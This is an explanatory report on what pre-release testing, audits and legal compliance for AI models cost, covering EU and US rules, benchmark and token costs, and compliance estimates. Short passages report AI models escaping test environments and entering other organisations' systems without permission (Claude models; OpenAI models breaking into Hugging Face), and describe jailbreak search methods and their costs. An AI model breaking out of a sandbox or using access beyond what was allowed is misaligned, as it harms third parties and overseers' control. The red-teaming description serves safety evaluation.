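# The economics of testing and auditing AI models before release

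## What is tested before an AI model is released, and who requires it?

The developer of an advanced AI model, the company that trains and releases it, usually tests the model before release for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and compliance with the law. The developer does most of this work, and outside evaluators, auditors and public authorities do some of it. Until recently nearly all of it was voluntary. Since August 2025, laws in the European Union and several American states have made parts of it compulsory, and in September 2026 six large companies promised the White House that they would also accept outside checks. The work takes money, skilled staff, computing power and time. How much it takes, and who pays, depends first on what the tests are and who requires them.

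### From the end of training to release

A newly trained large language model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly, so its developer trains it further on examples of instructions and good answers, a step called instruction fine-tuning. A first round of safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, typically comes right after this step, before the developer adds safety training or filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, calls this round "maximal capability evaluations" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. To find the limit of what the model can do, testers may retrain it, write elaborate prompts or connect it to software tools, because a determined misuser might do the same. The Forum advises them to start from a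 specific threat, such as a thief who has stolen the model but has little computing power to retrain it, rather than from an adversary with unlimited resources.

Developers can test in several ways whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The cheapest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with standard scoring, which a computer can usually run and the developer can reuse on its next model. Red-teaming is less standardized. People, or sometimes programs, deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm, and they find problems that nobody had thought to write a benchmark for. Neither method measures how much the model would help a real person, so some developers also run an uplift study. One group of participants gets the model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol. The developer uses the difference between the groups' results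 to estimate the risk that the model adds.

The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters, and tests again. These safeguard evaluations rely mainly on clever prompting. Some look for a "jailbreak", a prompt that defeats all the protections at once, while others check a single field such as biology. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating the evaluations after release when the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, fine-tunes the model, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

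Testing carries its own risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Tests of a model's hacking ability therefore need a secure environment.

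Outsiders can take part at any of these points. A government institute, a nonprofit or a specialist company can run an outside evaluation, which uses tests like the developer's own and whatever access the developer grants. An audit takes place during or after testing, because auditors need a record of what the developer did.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the EU's threshold for the most capable models, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. By the day of release in the EU, the developer also needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

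### How an evaluation, an audit and a conformity assessment differ

An evaluation examines the model. In biology, for example, testers might measure how often it gives usable instructions for a dangerous step when its safeguards are on.

An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's safety claims or practices against a standard, using information that is not public. For example, an auditor would want to know whether the developer ran the biology tests that its safety policy promised, whether it ran them on the version it released, and what it did about bad results. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, compares this with the work of the accounting firms that check company books. (The coalition campaigns for such audits and advised on several of the state bills described below.) A developer can do well on evaluations and badly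 in an audit if its safeguards are sound but it skipped half the tests it had promised. The reverse also happens, when a company exactly follows a poor safety plan.

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a company shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, it applies to AI systems for sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and not to the general model underneath. The company that builds the software, which often did not train the model, has to show that its data, records, human oversight and accuracy meet the Act's requirements. In many cases, the company can carry out the assessment itself.

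### Kinds of release and kinds of cost

The developer also chooses how to release the model. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service or its licensed partners. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run the model and modify it. This choice affects when testing has to happen, because a developer can repair a closed model's safeguards after release, but users can remove the safeguards from downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The European Commission notes that developers of the most capable open models may therefore need to address the risks before they publish the weights.

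A café that pays for one hygiene inspection a year, say €500, has a fixed cost, because the price is the same however many coffees it sells. The beans, milk and cup for one more coffee, say 60 cents, are its marginal cost. The inspection adds 50 cents to the cost of each coffee if the café sells 1,000 a year, but only one cent if it sells 50,000. Testing an AI model once before release is a fixed cost like the inspection, and the computing power needed to answer one more question is a marginal cost like the beans. The comparison is imperfect because safeguard tests are repeated with each update, and a filter that checks every conversation adds to marginal cost.

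Market structure means how many firms compete, how large they are, and how hard it is for new ones to enter. The same inspection fee may affect a town with one big café quite differently from a town with twenty small ones.

### Who requires what in December 2026

| Rule | Who is covered | Does it bind? | Dates | Must an outsider take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | Yes | Since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | No |
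| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models; the threshold is 10^25 training operations | Yes | As above | Not under the Act; a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that sell AI for listed sensitive uses or inside regulated products | Yes, once the dates arrive | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Sometimes |
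| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 training operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Yes | Enacted 2026 | Yes, an audit every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and state agencies | Yes, but not on developers | Enacted 2026 | No |
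| Virginia HB 797 | A state study commission | No duty on developers | Enacted 2026; licensing bill possible in early 2027 | No |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Yes, an auditor or evaluator |
| Audit proposals in Congress | Developers of advanced models | No | Not law | Proposed |

The AI Act regulates AI models separately from their uses. Its model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. All developers of these models must produce the paperwork described above, with an exemption for some open-source releases. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others of similar impact. Their developers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

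The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training. The European Commission put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because it has very many users.

The Act leaves open how developers should evaluate their models, so a voluntary code of practice provides guidance. Under the final code, of July 2025, developers of systemic-risk models should bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer has complied. Only a harmonised standard (a technical standard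 that the EU has officially recognised) does that, and the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

Missing standards also explain why the high-risk rules are late. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment as examples of uses these rules cover, along with safety components of products such as surgical robots. The European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards on how to comply, and then another in August. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledges that delays in standards and in national conformity assessment frameworks had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".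 The amendment postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

Whether a high-risk system needs an outside assessor depends on its type. Article 43 of the Act lets companies assess most of the listed uses themselves. For some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, they need a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has approved to do assessments) unless they have followed recognised standards in full. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure. The European Union clarified that an AI component does not automatically require the manufacturer to hire a notified body, and that the manufacturer may keep using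 a standards-based route where product law allows one.

American rules for frontier models (the most advanced ones) come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest model rules. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use outside evaluators. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, against California's usual 15 days.

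Illinois went further in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. New laws in California and Virginia, which the Transparency Coalition groups with the Illinois act, deal with auditors but do not yet require anyone to hire them. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for audit organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing.

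Washington has relied on promises. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as CGTN (2026) recalls in its report on a later Trump order. That order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in voluntary collaboration with industry. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It has four layers, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

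- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The third layer is closer to an audit than an evaluation because it covers the company's controls rather than the model. The accord does not specify what makes an auditor independent. It creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

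The deadlines came on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies "will aim to" hold its meeting by the same day, according to the White House text reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without having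 been audited.

Congress has not required outside audits. Federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors in August 2026 (Whitford, 2026, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*). The accord states that its measures may eventually belong in law.

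## What does it cost to run the tests?

A developer that tests a model before release pays for computing power, experts' time, building the tests and a secure place to run them. Computing costs are the best documented. Running an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a computer) through a public test once can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to nearly $10,000, depending mostly on the model and the length of the tasks. People and materials are harder to price, and in tests for the most dangerous abilities they can cost more than the computing.

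### Tokens and prices

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. The computing cost of a test is therefore:

*cost = tasks × tokens per task × repeats × price per token*

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 hacking exercises, allows it 2.5 million tokens on each, runs every exercise once and pays $5 per million tokens. If the agent uses its full allowance, the test takes 250 million tokens and costs $1,250.

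The $5 is an average, because sellers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Prices also vary widely between models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting of test costs by researchers who work with the EvalEval Coalition's project for sharing test results, lists $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 10 cents and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now old, but an evaluator still can't save money by choosing a cheaper model, because the test has to be run on the one the developer is about to release.

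The number of tokens used per task depends partly on the number of steps and on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and controls when it tries again. Token use can grow faster than the number of steps because an agent usually rereads the record of its earlier work before each new step. If every step adds the same amount of text, the agent reads 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 such amounts over 15 steps and 465 over 30 steps, almost four times as much. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge scientific ideas, reports that raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally. Sellers commonly charge less for text that the model has already read, so the cost doesn't rise quite as steeply as the token count.

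### What public tests have cost

One of the most detailed public records comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that runs agents on shared benchmarks and tracks the cost. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, each a single attempt at one task, across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 per attempt, but costs varied widely. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) analysed a later and slightly larger set of the project's results, which cost about $46,000. On a benchmark of 50 software faults, one task cost as little as 8 cents or as much as $32, depending on the model and the scaffold.

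The table gives the cost of one full pass, in which one agent attempts every task once. The figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles 50 airline customer-service requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Completes 165 general-assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
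| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces the results of 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

PaperBench is expensive because each task is a research project. Model fees for the agent are about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A second model then grades the work against more than 8,000 criteria, which costs another $1,320, and renting processors adds to the total. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, also made a version for the many groups that could not afford the full one. This version skips running the code and costs about $4,200.

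Spending more does not reliably produce a higher score. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. Testers running the "maximal capability" tests described in the previous section can't know beforehand which scaffold will get the most out of a new model, so they have to pay for several. Repeated testing adds to the cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes cheaper agent tests because one pass with a leading model costs a few hundred dollars and a team repeats it after each change to the prompt, the scaffold or the model. At $300 each, thirty passes would cost $9,000.

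Chance adds to the cost of testing, because an agent that solves a task today may fail it tomorrow with nothing changed. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent solved 60% of the tasks on a single run but only 25% of the tasks on all of eight runs. If it had the same 60% chance on every task each time, it would have solved fewer than 2% on all eight, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. A single run can't reveal this. Repeating the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard exercise eight times would have raised its cost from about $40,000 to about $320,000, and running PaperBench eight times on a single agent would cost more than $75,000. Eight runs cost eight times as much as one but reduce the error due to chance only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

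These are small sums for the largest developers. Training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million by the same accounting, so even the $320,000, which covers nine models, would be well under 1% of the cost of training one. A university group or a small nonprofit doesn't have a budget of that size.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Testers of earlier language models found ways to reduce high costs. They mostly used static tests, which score one answer to a fixed question. HELM, a large collection of such tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost up to $10,926 in fees for a single model. Later researchers cut the computation by 100 to 200 times and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Another group replaced a test of 14,000 questions with 100 well-chosen ones, with an error of about 2%. This worked because most of the questions added little information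 beyond what the others provided.

For agents, the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5. One reason is that agent benchmarks contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, while a static test may have thousands of questions, so there is less duplication to remove. Each remaining task still takes a full run with many steps. Also, a set of tasks that represents the whole benchmark well under one scaffold may represent it badly under another.

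Ndzomga shortens agent tests by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. The reasoning comes from the theory of school examinations. If a share *p* of candidates answer a question correctly, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is highest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed. It falls below 0.05 when 95% succeed and to zero when everyone does. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking. Ndzomga found that the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even when the agents used a scaffold that had played no part in choosing the tasks. The agents' actual scores were harder to predict. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, accuracy fell from 0.90 in the easiest comparison to 0.65 with an unfamiliar scaffold.

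A leaderboard only has to rank models, but a developer deciding whether to release one probably has to determine, under its safety policy, whether the model can do some dangerous thing, and a rank doesn't show that. The filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which are the tasks where a new danger would show up first. So a pre-release safety test would probably save less than the reported figure.

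*EarlyEval* keeps all the tasks but cuts individual attempts short. It uses a program trained to predict whether an attempt will succeed, based on the agent's behaviour so far, the text of the task and facts about the known solution. Once the prediction is clear, the tester can end the attempt and stop paying for it. In trials on three benchmarks, with each agent in turn left out of the training data, this reduced steps and tokens substantially and preserved both the ranking of the agents and each agent's success rate. That makes it more useful for safety work than a method that preserves only the ranking. However, because the program learns from older agents, it may wrongly predict failure for a much better agent that could recover from a position in which all of them failed.

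Testers could also save money by sharing the detailed records of their runs. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because earlier testers published only a single score and kept the rest private. Sharing would help with models already on the market, but it can do little before release, when hardly anyone has run the model.

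### How many tokens are enough?

Every agent test has a cut-off, and setting it low saves money but can hide what the model is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in *More compute, more capability*. Its researchers ran the same models on the same hacking tasks with small and large token budgets and estimated each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at the lower budget would have underestimated the time horizon of these models by a factor of about seven.

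A low token limit affects results most on long tasks. AISI has a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely. No model AISI tested did this with fewer than 30 million tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

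That study also found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 20, and gaining the same number of points again would require another 20-fold increase, to a billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the maximum cost of a single attempt would rise from $12.50 to $250 and then to $5,000.

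AISI explains the pattern by the amount of work in a task. Its researchers took 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the latter from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. For each task they found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded, and compared it with the time a person needs. The two are related by a power law:

*tokens needed = a × (human time)^b*

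Here *a* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. For a task that takes a person twice as long, an agent uses between about 1.6 times as many tokens (if *b* is 0.7) and twice as many (if *b* is 1).

AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a 40-hour task needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so if the one-hour task needs 5 million, the 40-hour task needs 66 million to 200 million. The rule of thumb is best treated as a loose guide to scale, because individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend and AISI has checked the trend only for hacking and software.

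A bigger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens are most useful where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see if it crashes. To avoid paying for useless tokens, Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, at several budgets. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for anything to work, falls as successes appear, and rises again once the extra money only prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable place to stop when estimating what an attack would cost, but testing what the model can do at all may require a larger one.

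Given these findings, the hacking test at the start of this section looks too small. The table shows what the same 100 tasks would cost at $5 per million tokens, with a larger budget and eight repeats.

| Tokens per task | Repeats | Total tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 | 250 million | $1,250 |
| 2.5 million | 8 | 2 billion | $10,000 |
| 50 million | 1 | 5 billion | $25,000 |
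| 50 million | 8 | 40 billion | $200,000 |

The last row costs 160 times as much as the first, but it is an upper limit. The table assumes $250 per attempt, whereas AISI, with a limit of 50 million tokens, paid around $10 on average and always less than $60. Many attempts presumably ended before the limit, and discounts for reread text would have lowered the cost of the rest. At $10 per attempt, running 100 tasks eight times each costs $8,000. Irregular's costs were similar, from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. A well-run test of this kind therefore probably costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing, though an evaluator who wants to be sure of finishing would need to budget more.

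### Experts and other people

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of how the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI tested safeguards by trying to get leading models to help with weapons and cyberattacks. The team had 1,500 candidate jailbreaks and 360 harmful requests. Trying every combination on four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, which the team considered too expensive. It first tried each jailbreak on 40 requests, using 240,000 prompts across the four models, and continued only with those that worked at least half the time on a subject. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the total at several hundred thousand prompts.

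FAR.AI published the average cost of finding one jailbreak that works across a whole subject, which it presents as the cost to an attacker. Multiplying that average by the number of jailbreaks found gives a rough estimate of FAR.AI's own spending. A random search found 63 such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, or about $3,700 in total, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each, or about $5,000. These totals don't include staff time.

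The search found no jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for either model, if one exists. Good safeguards therefore make testing more expensive. A few thousand dollars is enough to show that a model's safeguards are weak, but no fixed sum is enough to show that a model has no jailbreaks. The team left out methods that adapt to a model's replies. These work better against well-defended models, but each needs its own long search.

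Skilled people make the search far more productive. One experienced red-teamer put together 500 of the 1,500 candidates by hand, and 385 of those 500 (77%) worked on Grok 4.5. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 (6%) worked. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the handmade candidates and 2% of the random ones worked.

Some models take an expert much longer to break than others. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, a determined expert takes weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. At an assumed $100 an hour, three weeks of full-time work would cost $12,000, and four hours would cost $400.

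People also have to check the automated graders. For FAR.AI's test, outside specialists reviewed the 180 most technical requests, with two experts rating each. Five staff members then judged 600 of the models' responses and compared their verdicts with an automated grader's. Its verdicts matched theirs 89% of the time, but it missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks, so a developer that relied on it alone would have overestimated its safeguards.

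Testing people for comparison can cost far more than testing the AI model. METR's RE-Bench gives agents seven research-engineering problems, with up to eight hours for each, and one pass costs $140 to $840 in computing. For comparison, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts on the same problems. If each attempt took the full eight hours, the total would be 568 hours of skilled work, or about $57,000 at $100 an hour. METR can reuse the human results when it tests the next model.

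An uplift study in biology, which also needs a control group, is harder to reuse. The main cost is participants × hours × hourly pay. With two groups of 50 people, 40 hours of laboratory work per person and pay of $30 an hour (all illustrative figures), participant pay comes to $120,000. The developer must also pay for the laboratory, materials, supervisors and safety precautions. Halving the statistical error takes four times as many people, which would add $360,000 in participant pay. A result for one model is also weak evidence about a much more capable successor, so somebody has to recruit a new group and give it the new model.

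### Building tests and keeping them secure

The computing cost of creating a benchmark can be modest. *Proof of Time* cost $11,364 in model fees, including all its experiments. Writing and checking the tasks also takes skilled labour, and mistakes are easy to make. In the original version of one airline customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. On two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected about 40% of the runs.

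Building tests is also a recurring expense, because models outgrow even good ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Suppose a benchmark costs $100,000 to build. If it remains useful for ten model releases, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each, but if models outgrow it after two, it adds $50,000.

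Materials for the hardest hacking tests can be very expensive. A zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, makes a good test item because the model can't have read the answer during training. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, the chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular benchmark around such flaws. He says that one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, at least two and a half times the most expensive computing bill in the worked example. They might not stay useful as test items for long either, since a responsible tester would want the maker to fix them.

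One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price but move the risk to whoever runs the software. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Gleave thinks ordinary good security is no longer enough to contain an agent of this kind. Evaluators have to pay for isolated computers and for monitoring that would catch an escape, and longer tests use those systems for more time.

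Evaluators also have to pay for security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to reach publicly available models and ran up a large bill on it. Two months later, others tried to get internal data from its systems and failed. METR (2026) regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator's yearly spending on computers, staff and security is much larger than the price of any one benchmark. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

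### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

Token prices are falling, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. Evaluators' computing bills would therefore shrink if they kept running the same tests.

But the tasks worth testing are getting longer. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could by then complete some tasks that would take people weeks. In one such test, rebuilding an existing program from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that is $5,000 for one attempt and $40,000 for eight. AISI can have paid at most about $1.20 per million for an attempt that used its whole budget, and even at that rate eight attempts would cost $9,600.

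AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9-fold a year. By the power law, an attempt at the longest tasks within a model's reach would then need between 3.5 and 5.9 times as many tokens each year. To keep the cost of that attempt steady, the price per token would have to fall by roughly 71% to 83% a year. Those horizons come from tests with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, the recent trend is about 60% steeper, so the price would have to fall even faster.

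Evaluators have to test the newest model, which is often among the most expensive on sale, so cheap tokens from last year's model don't help them. AISI is working on ways to use short, cheap runs to predict how a model would perform with a large budget. If these methods prove reliable, the computing cost of testing could stop rising with the length of the tasks.

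## What do legal compliance and outside audits cost?

Besides running tests, a company pays for the paperwork, procedures and outside checks that show it has obeyed the law or kept its safety promises. For one high-risk AI system in the EU, estimates range from under €20,000 a year to €600,000 upfront. Much of the gap comes from whether the estimate includes a quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting its products. For a general-purpose model, one detailed estimate puts compliance at roughly €1 million, a small fraction of what the model costs to build. An outside audit of a frontier developer might cost from a few hundred thousand euros to several million. Nearly all of these figures are forecasts, because the EU's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 and deep audits of AI companies are still rare.

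### Costs per company and costs per system

Several later estimates use figures from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The European Commission paid for the study while drafting the AI Act, and a proposal is easier to defend if its costs look bearable.

The team took as its example an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated the yearly cost of meeting five requirements:

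- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. It consists of 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour (€10,977), a fifth of a specialist's working year (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and extra data (€500). Some of the staff hours, such as those spent learning the rules, would presumably fall mostly in the first year.

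The company then has to prove that it complies, and the study priced two ways of doing so. In the first, a product examination, a notified body (an officially approved assessor) checks one system. The study estimated €18,200 for 49 hours of the assessor's time, at €300 to €400 an hour, and €4,800 for the company's own paperwork. The total of €23,000 falls to €16,800 if the product already goes through another assessment and the two can share work. In the second, the notified body approves the company's quality management system and then reviews the documents for each product.

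The table sorts the study's figures by when the company pays and what it pays for. The quality-system figures are based on a company with 100 employees and include the cost of a separate system for information security.

| Cost | How often | For each | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the five requirements | Yearly | System | €29,277 |
| Product examination | Once | System | €16,800 to €23,000 |
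| New quality system, with its first audit | Once | Company | €180,000 to €292,550 |
| Upgrade of an existing quality system, with audit | Once | Company | €104,750 to €137,300 |
| Product documents and their review under a quality system | Once | System | €13,000 to €37,500 |
| Running the quality system, with a yearly audit | Yearly | Company | €71,400 |

A company with no quality system and one high-risk product would pay between €294,000 and €431,000 in the first year if it took the quality-system route, and about €101,000 in each later year. With five such products, the first year would cost €463,000 to €698,000, which is only €93,000 to €140,000 per product. (These sums may be slightly high, because some paperwork could appear in two rows.)

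The quality-system figures come largely from only two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a company launching one medical device. At a workshop, six of the 11 experts who responded thought his numbers were the most realistic.

The study also assumed that an outsider would check every system, but the final Act lets companies assess most of the listed uses themselves. Outside assessors' fees make up about a third of the upfront cost of the quality-system route, so without them a company with no existing quality system would pay roughly €125,000 to €225,000.

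### Why other estimates are higher

Critics and supporters of the Act were already arguing in 2021 about whether estimates of its cost should include the quality system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, included it in his estimate. Commission staff left it out of theirs because most companies that make AI systems already have one, and said that including it would be "misleading". Whether it should be included depends on the company. Experts told Renda and colleagues that most established makers of medical devices have a quality system, whereas a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications may well have to build one.

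In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations with five to 4,000 employees about what they expected to pay for compliance. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated yearly costs of €200,000 to €300,000.

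The €29,277 figure covers one system and leaves out the quality system, so it is not directly comparable with these much higher numbers. With the quality system included, the 2021 study gives about €101,000 a year after the first year, almost the same as the €100,000 for staff. The medical company's figure also falls within the 2021 study's range for setting up a quality system and getting one product approved. Only the legal technology companies' estimates are clearly higher. That difference may be real, since these companies told interviewers that they struggle to reconcile the Act's record-keeping rules with professional secrecy laws, which vary between EU countries.

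The interviewers had a stake in the study's findings. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would benefit from lighter rules. He also runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems and could gain customers from strict rules. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* names the association and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, as the organisations behind the study.

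Estimates also differ in how they treat work that a company would do anyway. A careful developer tests its product's accuracy and keeps records whether or not a law requires it, so only the extra work is a cost of the law. Renda and colleagues estimated that existing practice and growing experience would reduce the yearly cost by about 36% by 2025, from €29,277 to about €18,700. The size of this reduction is uncertain. The study based it on how heavily each industry used data, assuming that heavier users were better prepared, and its totals imply a reduction of only about 10% for 2022. Kilian and colleagues report the companies' expectations without this deduction.

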